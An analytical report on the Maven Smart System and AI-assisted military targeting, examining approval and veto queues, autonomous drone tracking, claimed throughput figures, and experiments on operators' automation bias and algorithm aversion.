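In Stanley's demonstration, people selected a target by approving it, clicking to move it from one stage to the next. Neither the demonstration nor CSIS's account covers what happens to a card that nobody acts on. A designer could let it wait, delete it after a set time, send it to another officer or let it go forward. If the card waits, the truck may have left and a bus may have parked in its place by the time someone approves the strike. An approval rule therefore needs a time limit or a fresh check of the location.

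Letting the card go forward is selection by veto. How much this matters depends on how many candidates people have time to check. For example, 45 of the detector's 145 candidates are real targets and 100 are false alarms. If an operator has time to check only 45 candidates and makes no mistakes, an approval rule sends forward only the real targets the operator checked, while a veto rule sends forward all 45 real targets and every false alarm the operator didn't check.

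The order of the queue determines how much the operator achieves. In the table, the 45 candidates with the highest confidence scores are assumed to include 35 real targets, and the other 10 real targets are assumed to be spread evenly among the remaining 100 candidates.

| Order in which the operator checks | Real targets that go forward under approval | False alarms that go forward under veto |
|---|---|---|
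| Random | about 14 | about 69 |
| Highest scores first | 35 | 90 |
| Lowest scores first | about 5 | about 60 |

Showing the highest-scoring candidates first works well when the operator must approve each one, because the operator quickly reaches most of the real targets. It is the worst of these orders when candidates go forward unless vetoed, because the operator spends the available time on the strongest candidates while the doubtful ones go forward unchecked. Switching a system from approval to veto without reordering its queue would therefore make the human check weaker than it needs to be.

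### Batches and deadlines

A system can also let an operator approve many candidates with one click. If each of 20 candidates has a 95% chance of being a real target and the errors are independent, an operator who approves the whole batch because it looks right has about a 64% chance of approving at least one false target.

Stanley's demonstration followed one vehicle through the process. But CSIS reports that Maven's language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, which could tempt staff to handle candidates in groups.

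Ten launchers parked together are easier to recognize as a rocket unit when they are shown as a group than when they appear on ten separate cards. Directive 3000.09 also allows an operator to select a specific group of targets. Grouping becomes a problem when a filter defines the group. An operator who looks at 20 trucks and approves them has made 20 selections quickly. One who approves everything labeled "rocket launcher" with a score above 0.9 is much closer to choosing a class, especially if the software keeps adding new detections to the batch afterward.

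Deadlines can arise even if nobody programs them. Probasco writes that army leaders want firing units to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Artificial Bureaucracy calculates that each person in a team of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. If an analyst and an officer both have to look at every candidate, that falls to 36 seconds. The hourly figure is a goal, not a measured rate, but any queue that grows faster than people can clear it creates the same pressure.

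### What the operator can check

An operator may learn more from a few seconds of the original video than from a minute with a candidate's card. Probasco describes a case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. They would have struggled to notice this if the system had shown them only a list of labels.

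Whether the screen shows the confidence score also matters, because without it a truck that barely passed the threshold gets the same yellow box as one the model matched strongly. Artificial Bureaucracy says Maven's models produce "confidence intervals," probably meaning these scores, but doesn't say whether the officer who approves a strike sees them.

Maven's main advantage here is putting many kinds of information in one place. CSIS reports that the version used by US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An analyst who doubts a label can move from drone video to radar or intercepted signals without leaving the map, and might then discover that a "tank" is a decoy.

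Using several sources to confirm a target helps only if the sources are independent. Artificial Bureaucracy retells Lindsay's account of a 1999 strike during NATO's air war over Kosovo. The CIA had a street address for a Yugoslav supply agency but no coordinates, so its analysts worked out a location from three outdated maps. The strike hit the Chinese embassy, 440 meters from the intended building, and killed three journalists. Reviewers missed the error because each review relied on the one before, which Lindsay says "created the illusion of multiple validations."

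The same thing could happen on a Maven screen. Suppose a model labels the truck a rocket launcher, an analyst repeats the label in a report, and the system then lists that report beside the detection. The officer sees two sources that agree, but both come from the same pixels. To judge them properly, the officer needs to know where the information in each came from.

### When a drone follows the target by itself

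In Ukraine, the person who chooses the target is often the pilot of a small attack drone. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and marks a vehicle, and software on the drone then keeps the vehicle in view and steers toward it. On some drones, the onboard software also recognizes objects and offers the pilot boxes to choose from. Drones use tracking software because radio links often fail near the end of the flight, when the enemy may jam the signal or a hill may block it as the drone descends.

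The human role can change twice in one attack. The pilot is in the loop until they mark the truck. The drone then proceeds by itself, but the pilot is still on the loop while the link works, because they can watch the drone and turn it away. If the link fails, the pilot is out of the loop.

Suppose a drone flies at 20 meters per second, the pilot marks a truck from 800 meters away, and the link fails 500 meters from the truck. The pilot can supervise for 15 seconds, and the drone then flies alone for 25. If an ambulance stops beside the truck in that time, or the tracking software switches to a similar vehicle, nobody can call off the attack.

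The pilot still has some advantages over an officer in a command post, because the pilot sees the video directly, deals with one target at a time and chose it less than a minute before impact. But if the connection is lost, a candidate in an approval queue stays waiting, whereas a drone designed to get past jamming has to keep going, because otherwise the software would be of little use.

Designers can reduce this problem by making the drone abort if its tracker's confidence that it is following the same object drops too low. That would help if the truck disappeared under a bridge, but not in the case of the ambulance. Some drones avoid the radio problem by trailing an optical fiber, which lets the pilot watch and steer until impact as long as the fiber doesn't break.

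Software that chooses the target changes the operator's role more. If a drone searches an area for anything that looks like a rocket launcher, the operator has chosen the area and the type of object but not a specific target. If the link fails early, supervision ends before the drone has found a target.

| Arrangement | Last human decision that the attack requires | If nobody answers or the link fails | When supervision ends |
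|---|---|---|---|
| Command-post queue with approval | Someone orders the strike | The attack stops | When the weapon is beyond recall |
| Command-post queue with veto | Someone sets the rules | The attack proceeds | When the time to object runs out |
| Targeting software linked to an aircraft | The pilot releases the missile | The pilot doesn't fire | At release, unless someone can redirect the missile |
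| Drone that follows a marked target | The pilot marks the target | The drone keeps going | When the link fails, or at impact |
| Drone that chooses its own target | Someone launches it with an area and a list of classes | The drone keeps searching and may attack | At the last contact |

### What forces use and what companies advertise

The Maven Smart System is spreading beyond the combatant commands and beyond targeting. The Pentagon now also uses it for logistics and budgeting data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026), and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands and organizations in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The number of users is less certain. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by applying Palantir's claimed growth rate to a count from May 2025, while Manson told Democracy Now! in March 2026 that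 there were more than 25,000 accounts.

Units that use the software may not use every function. The Kentucky National Guard describes a field artillery brigade in the Middle East that used Maven daily to scan for enemy systems and identify areas of interest, and says that Maven was not replacing the intelligence analyst's job. The main public evidence of weapon recommendations in combat is Stanley's own account of Iran. No public figures show how often officers there accepted the top-ranked option, so it isn't possible to say how much the ranking influenced them.

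Most of the evidence for automatic links from sensor to weapon comes from Palantir, which sells them. The company told Janes that its automated strike process "works," and Janes understands that some European militaries are further along with such links than others. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defense work in the UK, said that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal limits. If so, the customer partly chooses the human's role, and a demonstration of the software can't show what a particular army has chosen.

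DefenseScoop reports that Northrop Grumman demonstrated "autonomous target detection" through Maven with its new Lumberjack drone during a recent exercise. Detection is only the first step of the kill chain, so this doesn't mean the drone chose what to attack.

In Ukraine, pilots already use drones that follow a marked target in combat. Public evidence shows much less clearly how often drones there find and choose targets by themselves. Camouflage is probably one reason pilots still choose targets themselves, since Matviyuk, in Livingstone, says automatic targeting captures only a small share of them.

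## How much time machine detection saves

A detector can save an analyst most of the time spent looking for a truck, but the analyst still has to check that it's the right one. Psychologists who study visual search have a simple formula that separates these two tasks.

### Looking and confirming

Suppose someone looks through a set of similar objects one at a time and stops on reaching the target. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the average time this takes as:

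Search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to inspect one of them and dismiss it, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because the searcher will, on average, reach the target about halfway through the set. A perfect cue, such as an arrow that always points at the target, leaves only one object to inspect:

Cued search time = a + T

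In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, a perfect cue cut the time people needed to find an object in a room from about 10 seconds to 5. From those results, the researchers calculated that *a* was 4.6 seconds and *T* was 0.33 seconds. The table applies these values to scenes of different sizes.

| Other objects in the scene | Unaided search | Search with a perfect cue |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 9.9 seconds | about 4.9 seconds |
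| 100 | about 21 seconds | about 4.9 seconds |
| 1,000 | about 170 seconds | about 4.9 seconds |

The saving grows with the size of the scene, but the cued time never falls below *a*. With a perfect cue, confirming and responding take up about 93% of the remaining time, and a better detector can't shorten them. Once software does the searching, a force that wants more speed has to check less, check faster or add people.

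In the 2023 experiment, 56 students wore augmented-reality headsets and searched for one object among 48 made of toy bricks. An arrow saved them about 10 seconds, close to what the formula predicts, but when it pointed at the wrong object, they usually accepted it. Another aid kept a picture of the target in view. With it, the students were more accurate but slower than with no aid, and they were probably slower in part because they compared the picture closely with the objects in front of them. Because the experiment tested students searching for toy-brick objects rather than soldiers watching drone video, the general pattern is a better guide to targeting than the exact number of seconds.

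Real detectors also produce false alarms. The detector in the earlier example, with 31% precision, marks about three objects for every real target. If rejecting a false alarm takes as long as confirming a target, the operator spends about 16 seconds per real target instead of 4.9. That is still far less than 170 seconds, but it is more than an unaided search of 32 objects would take. At these values, the detector saves time only in scenes with more than about 70 other objects.

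The formula also assumes that a target is present. An analyst who searches 1,000 objects with no target among them has to inspect every one, which takes 330 seconds. Since targets are rare, much of a detector's benefit may come from letting analysts skip empty scenes. Analysts can skip a scene only if they trust the detector when it marks nothing, which means accepting that they won't see any target it missed.

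Confirming a military target takes far longer than 4.6 seconds. Suppose it takes ten minutes to compare other sources, check the no-strike list and estimate the harm to civilians. Finding the truck among 1,000 objects without help brings the total to about 12 minutes and 45 seconds. A perfect detector would cut that by only about a fifth.

Larger savings have to come from the other work, much of which used to be clerical. CSIS reports that Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that before these tools, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, said that mundane tasks took up 80% of analysts' time. If software did all of that work and analysts thought for as long as before, they could work about 33 times faster on Cukor's estimate and 5 times faster on Shanahan's. Both estimates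 are impressions from men who ran the program, and the gap between them shows how rough they are. Still, they make it plausible that Maven could save a lot of time without anyone checking less.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff.

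The apparent hundredfold gain comes from 20 people working in exercises that begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco also doesn't define "performance." The cell might have matched the number of targets per day, the time per target or something else, and each would be a different kind of gain.

The count of 2,000 is also uncertain. Artificial Bureaucracy describes it as the number of people who worked on targeting for the entire theater, a broader job than handling time-critical targets. If so, the comparison is between a small cell and a whole organization, including people whose work may not have been necessary for the exercise.

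Some of the labor also moved elsewhere. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI companies that helped develop the system, and her team watched company engineers work beside the soldiers during an exercise. Other people labeled the training images. A fair comparison would include a share of this work, although one model can serve many targeting cells at once.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a much bolder claim in a Bloomberg interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those numbers, each target took 1.3 to 2.6 weeks of one person's time in 2003. Even working 12 hours a day for 14 days, the person in 2026 would have had about five minutes for each of the 2,000 targets.

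Establishing what a building is, who uses it and what a strike would do to its neighbors takes more than five minutes, unless other people have already done most of the work. Sankar was probably counting only one part of the job, such as assembling existing information into a plan. He also works for the company that sells the software, and he didn't explain how anyone measured the gain.

### A thousand an hour or a thousand a day

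Some accounts of Maven refer to 1,000 targets an hour and others to 1,000 a day. The hourly figure comes from army leaders' goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* calls these decisions targets in its headline but gives the goal as "1,000 tactical decisions an hour" in the text.

The corps also ran a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes it as a way to make sure the corps's data was ready, so the exercise's name isn't evidence that anyone reached that rate.

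The daily target figure comes from Manson's 2026 book and is a claim about capacity. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), an official says the rate was under 100 targets a day at first, 1,000 with computer vision, and up to 5,000 with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The hourly and daily figures can both be correct. A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, so a staff making 1,000 decisions an hour could reach that total by approving about 4% of the candidates.

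Accounts of the book also differ on what the official was counting. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that the system could "process" 1,000 targets a day and later 5,000. The Verge describes these as targets hit, and *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that language models allow America to "identify and hit" 5,000 a day.

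"Process" fits the evidence better. According to The Verge, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. American forces must therefore have been able to hit several hundred targets in a major attack long before Maven existed. CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. That can't be true of strikes in general, but it could be true of something narrower, such as the number of new targets one staff can prepare in a day.

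The pace of strikes later in the war also counts against 5,000 hits a day. By the 32nd day, the Trump administration claimed 11,000 targets struck, or about 340 a day, whereas 5,000 a day would have given a total of 160,000. Newsmax reports 300 to 500 a day after three weeks and credits the figure to CSIS.

It isn't clear how much of even this pace was due to Maven. Manson told Democracy Now! that the first day's 1,000 strikes were "not exclusively down to AI," and she told Hendrix that such a number could be reached without AI. A country that chooses when to start a war can prepare its first targets in advance, and the number it hits then depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. The later slowdown might reflect a shortage of munitions, a shortage of good targets or a decision to strike less. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the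 war.

The figures from Ukraine are smaller but more specific. In 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets, which it passed to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest." According to Kraus, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The Ukrainians still had to decide what to attack, and the models may have marked far more than the corps sent.

### From detection to strike

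A staff's daily target total doesn't measure how long it takes to handle each one. A staff could finish 1,000 targets a day while spending two hours on each if it worked on about 83 at a time. The daily total may matter more for buildings, but when a rocket launcher is about to drive away, the delay in handling it determines whether anyone can hit it.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has described a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds. That is believable for some steps, such as drawing a box around a truck or ranking the weapons that could reach it, but in most cases not for the whole chain. In Stanley's demonstration, for example, the vehicle that ranked first was still more than four minutes from its target.

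Manson describes an attack in Ukraine in which the United States identified what it believed was a mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. That was fast, but it is a single success that somebody chose to tell her about, and the 18 minutes don't include the time the Americans had already spent finding and checking the launcher.

Human approval can take longer than everything the software does. The Field Artillery Association reports that the 18th Airborne Corps completed its review of a sensitive target within two hours during an exercise, and presents this as an achievement. If the review takes two hours, cutting detection from ten minutes to ten seconds shortens the process by less than a tenth.

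Planned air strikes take even longer. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published Probasco's study, describes a decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning each day's flights. It argues that decision-support software could let the military revisit that timeline. Until then, a detector that finds a bunker an hour sooner makes little difference if the strike is planned for three days later.

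### What language models add

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. The vision models described earlier still find the trucks, while language models mostly speed up the work that follows.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can look for patterns across detections and also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents describe tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for handling the slow process of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

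Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the truck with the rocket launcher belongs to an enemy unit. Reading twenty reports from the area might take half an hour. A language model could summarize them in seconds, and the analyst could read the summary in a minute. This saves time if the summary is right, but an analyst who reads only the summary has checked less of the evidence. To find out whether the summary left something out, the analyst would have to spend much of the half hour reading the reports.

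Sources disagree about how much of the process these language models assist with. In NPR's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding in Iran*, Manson says they help with everything except the final sign-off, including matching weapons to targets. Artificial Bureaucracy argues that they don't match weapons to targets and mainly summarize documents and answer questions. Both could be partly right, since a separate algorithm could rank the weapons while a language model presents the options or drafts a plan around them. Artificial Bureaucracy also argues, with good support, that Maven's core functions came years before its language models, which Palantir added in late 2024.

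No public test supports the fivefold figure. It might refer to the time for a whole attack, the time for paperwork or the number of candidates in the system. The gain could also differ widely between targets. A language model is more useful for a headquarters described in hundreds of reports than for a truck that a drone first detected a minute ago.

### The time left for checking

If people check every target, the claimed rates limit how long they can spend on each one. Twenty people working around the clock have a combined 28,800 minutes each day. The table divides that time by the reported rates and adds two rates for a single officer.

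| Rate | People checking | Most time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 500 targets a day | 20 | 58 to 96 person-minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day | 20 | about 29 person-minutes |
| 5,000 targets a day | 20 | under 6 person-minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 20 | 72 seconds |
| 30 targets an hour | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 80 targets an hour | 1 | 45 seconds |

The table combines figures from different settings. The 20 people come from an exercise, the rates of 1,000 and 5,000 from an official's claim about capacity, and the rate of 300 to 500 from a war in which far more than 20 people may have been checking targets. With 200 people and 5,000 targets a day, each target could get almost an hour. So the table can't show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. It does show that the small staff and the high rate, which supporters often mention together, would leave very little time for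 checking if both were true.

The times are also upper limits, because they assume that all 20 people work 24 hours a day and do nothing but check. If each works a 12-hour shift, the 29 minutes fall to about 14 and the 6 minutes to about 3. False alarms also reduce the time available. At the 31% precision in the earlier example, the staff must check about three candidates for every real target. At 5,000 targets a day, that leaves under two minutes per candidate, even if everyone works around the clock.

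An officer of the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly said that he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The figures are widely attributed to Manson's 2024 Bloomberg feature. This seems to be one officer's estimate of his own best pace. It didn't come from a timed trial, and CSIS doesn't mention it in its survey of what Maven has achieved, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

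Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show which part of the operator's work became 75 seconds shorter. Nothing is lost if he used to spend that time copying coordinates from one program to another, but if he spent it looking at the image, he now approves targets with less evidence.

Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept," which suggests he may have been looking at each target less. GZERO Media adds that the officer, an artillery targeter, was skeptical at first and had little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. With a clear image, 45 seconds is enough for an operator to make a real decision about a tank in an open field, but it is almost no help in deciding who is inside a building.

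### What speed is worth

The simplest argument for speed is that some targets move away quickly. If a launcher fires and leaves within 20 minutes, a staff that needs 30 will never hit it, however careful it is. Cutting the process to 15 minutes gives the staff a chance to hit the launcher and may protect the people the next rocket would have hit.

Commanders also worry that an opponent will speed up. SpaceNews reported that a US defense intelligence official said China sees a race to be the first to weaponize AI, and that both countries want to strike many targets quickly. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes the aim as acting fast enough to get ahead of the enemy's thinking.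 An army that can find and hit enemy artillery before it moves may destroy the guns before they can be used.

Machine detection can reduce errors as well as save time. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as a manual process with many chances for error, and people can't mistype coordinates they don't have to retype. Manson told Bateman that five people could watch a screen all day and still miss a lot. CSIS goes further and writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor or judgment, but it cites no measurement of either. Its figures cover speed, volume and staffing.

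Critics reply that a count of targets doesn't measure how many were correct or what hitting them achieved. Artificial Bureaucracy cites Marc Garlasco, who ran high-value targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion and recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. None of the strikes killed its intended target, but a measure of throughput would count all 50 as targets processed and struck.

The essay blames the speed of the process, which is harder to prove. Leaders on the run change location often, so a slower process might have missed them too. The bombs hit where Garlasco's team had aimed them, but the intelligence about who was there was wrong. The case does show that the military can become very efficient at hitting the wrong places, and that it can't detect this from its own count of strikes.

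In the Vietnam War, the US Air Force scattered about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and sent aircraft to wherever computers predicted that supply trucks would be. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA found that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The sensors couldn't distinguish trucks from ox carts, and the North Vietnamese triggered them with recordings of engines. Maven's cameras give people much more to check than those sensors did, but a count of targets that comes only from the targeting system has the same weakness.

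The best evidence that slowing down helps is Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 air war, summarized in Artificial Bureaucracy. Shifts led by British officers, who stopped to reconsider risks before approving strikes, had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant harm to civilians. But the British also worked under stricter rules of engagement and may have handled different targets, so these results can't all be credited to the extra time. Friendly fire is also rare enough that its absence from a few shifts could be luck.

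Demand for more targets can lower the standard for what counts as one. During NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, General Wesley Clark asked for 2,000 targets, which made it easy to justify a target by almost any link to the Yugoslav government. Kraus raises a similar concern that Maven, by making targeting easier, may lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. The number of wrongful strikes could then rise even if the error rate fell. For example, a 5% error rate over 100 strikes would mean 5 mistakes, while a 2% rate over 1,000 strikes would mean 20.

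Speed gives an army an advantage only while it is faster than its enemy. If both sides halve the time they take to decide, neither gains an advantage, and both have half as long to notice a mistake. Breaking Defense (2026) describes supporters who expect automated machines to fight a future world war faster than humans can understand. At that pace, a person could still set the rules beforehand but couldn't follow or stop individual attacks.

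Most of these arguments for speed apply to mobile targets and to combat against an enemy who can shoot back, and much less to a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. If software cuts the work on each warehouse from an hour to 12 minutes, the staff can prepare five times as many targets, or prepare the same number and use the 48 minutes saved on each to find out what is inside.

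## How well operators catch the machine's errors

A human check on candidate targets works only if the operator catches the detector's errors. Operators can fail by trusting the machine too much or too little, and the same person can do both in one shift.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an operator to act on wrong output (an error of commission), for example by approving a logging truck as a target because the detector labeled it a rocket launcher. It can also lead an operator to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission), for example by overlooking a launcher in plain view because it has no box around it.

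Errors of omission can endanger civilians as well as let targets escape. If nobody has recorded a clinic on the map, an officer may take the lack of a no-strike marking as evidence that the building is not protected, and skip checking it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, illustrate its dangers with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own mistaken judgment. Distrust may not have been the cause, since people under that much stress can misread a correct display. Either way, the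 case is a reason not to assume that a human who overrules a machine makes an attack less likely.

### Following an arrow to the wrong object

Warden and colleagues designed their toy-brick search experiment partly to find out what people do when a cue is wrong. Each of the 56 students first studied a picture of the target object for five seconds. The cue was always right for 28 of them. The researchers told the other 28 that the cue might be wrong, and it was wrong on 17% of their trials. On those trials, the target wasn't in the room, and the cue indicated an object that resembled it but differed in two respects, such as color and shape. The correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present."

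The students chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right, but only 13% of the time when it was wrong. A small map that highlighted the object's position gave almost the same results. With the aid that kept a picture of the target in view, accuracy fell less, from 80% to 43%. Students with no aid were right about 65% of the time.

The students took longer to respond when the arrow was wrong, so some may have had doubts, but they usually chose the object anyway. Warden and colleagues think the picture helped because students could compare it directly with the object in front of them, whereas with the arrow they had to rely on memory.

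The arrow left people almost unable to catch its mistakes, so it is a much worse choice when selecting the wrong object can kill someone than when the task is finding a part in a warehouse. It would be sensible in the warehouse because it was much faster than the picture and slightly more accurate overall. With 83% of cues right, these scores average out to about 76% for the arrow and 74% for the picture, so a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the arrow for either task.

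The students also lost accuracy by failing to follow good cues. Those whose cues were always right were 92% accurate with the best aid, although they could have scored 100% by following it every time. The instructions told them that the cue was always correct but also urged them to check. The missing 8% could reflect both distrust and ordinary mistakes.

Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, so each accuracy figure for wrong cues rests on about 56 trials. The objects were also deliberately hard to tell apart, and the students weren't trained searchers. However, Warden and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which soldiers looked for enemy targets using cues that were right 85% of the time. An arrow in a head-mounted display helped the soldiers more than a hand-held display when it was right and misled them more when it was wrong. Soldiers using head-mounted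 cues were also worse at noticing other dangers that had no cue, which is an error of omission.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are less easily misled than other people their age. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

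After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether people were told that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still in training.

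The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, only where the AI advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Didn't change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

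Cadets showed automation bias, following wrong advice, less than half as often as the public did, on both the unadjusted rates (3.9% against 9.0%) and the adjusted ones (8.3% against 18.2%). The unadjusted rates are too low because the trials counted seem to include those with correct advice. Five easier rounds for 702 people, with AI advice in about 45% of them, makes about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 that the researchers counted for the public. The adjusted rates are therefore a better guide to what people do when the machine is wrong.

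The same counting problem affects the last row, which Kahn and colleagues present as algorithm aversion. They write that they counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The totals suggest that they also counted people whose first answer was right, who received advice that agreed with it, and who therefore had nothing to change. These numbers don't establish the researchers' conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

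The reason for the cadets' advantage is unclear. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task probably isn't the whole explanation. But the groups also differed in nationality, in the year they took part and in their knowledge of AI, and the experiment can't separate the effect of military training from these.

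The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human. This is the best evidence that they were well calibrated, meaning that their trust matched the adviser's likely accuracy. Neither testing nor the type of adviser had much effect on the public. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, although it couldn't help anyone here because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random.

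Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but that seems to overlook Yeh and Wickens's study of soldiers. The participants were cadets answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and an officer who has used a good system for six months might behave differently. Because everyone received advice before they could revise an answer, the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission.

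### Changing one's mind about people

Experiments with simulated threats suggest that people show automation bias even when they care about the result. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants identified people as enemies or civilians and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's opinions were random, yet they reduced participants' accuracy by about 20% in both experiments.

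Participants were less willing to give up an identification of "civilian" than one of "enemy." If operators behave the same way, a machine's disagreement will be less likely to sway them toward an attack than away from one. But this protection works only if the operator has already identified the person as a civilian. In an approval queue, the operator sees the machine's label first and may not have formed their own judgment.

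A machine's answer can also make people suspect someone they would otherwise have ignored. In an experiment reported in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants tried to identify which of several people was a terrorist. Nobody working without help chose the person labeled C. Among those told that an AI had chosen C, 35% chose C too, and some said that advanced AI couldn't be wrong. Most still chose someone else, but C became the most common choice.

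Studies of office and medical work don't settle how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that many studies report it while others find little or none. The results are mixed even among studies of experts who accept or reject a single recommendation from a system. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every operator will accept whatever appears on the screen, and more useful to ask which conditions make operators likely to do so.

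### Rare errors and long watches

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After many empty images, people stop searching sooner and become more likely to answer "nothing there."

Military targets are rare in raw video, and analysts can get bored searching for them, which is a reason to use a detector. Once the detector does the searching, the operator's job is to find its mistakes, which become rarer as the detector improves. If 31% of candidates are real, most are false alarms, and the operator has good reason to stay suspicious. If 98% are real, an operator who reviews 500 candidates in a shift will see about ten false alarms, usually after dozens of correct candidates in a row.

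In a review of experiments on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera concluded that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. This is partly reasonable, because someone who wants to give the most correct answers should accept the machine's output more readily when it is usually right. But wrongly approving a strike does far more harm than spending a few minutes on a second look, so an operator shouldn't aim only for the most correct answers.

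This may be what happened to the artillery targeter in Manson's book who described clicking "accept, accept, accept." As GZERO Media relays her account, the process now moves so fast that it is eroding people's ability to cross-check. The clicks alone don't show that he was wrong to accept, because if nearly all the candidates were real targets, nearly all his clicks were correct. Judging whether he was still checking would require figures on what he did with the false candidates, and none are public.

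Long watches make the problem worse. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half hour. An operator who reviews candidates has more to do than Mackworth's observers, so the decline may be slower. But the work starts to resemble his test when the right response to almost every candidate is the same click.

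### What gets through the check

The detector in the earlier example sends the operator 45 real targets and about 100 false alarms. How many wrong approvals result depends on two habits, how often the operator accepts real targets and how often they accept false alarms:

Wrong share of approvals = false alarms accepted ÷ (real targets accepted + false alarms accepted)

Suppose the operator accepts 95% of the real targets, or about 43. The table shows what happens as the operator becomes less careful about rejecting the false ones.

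| Share of false alarms accepted | False alarms approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | about 4% |
| 10% | 10 | about 19% |
| 40% | 40 | about 48% |
| 100% | 100 | about 70% |

About one in five of an operator's approvals is wrong even when the operator rejects nine out of ten false alarms, because the operator starts with more than twice as many false alarms as real targets. If the operator rejects only six out of ten, almost half of all approvals are wrong.

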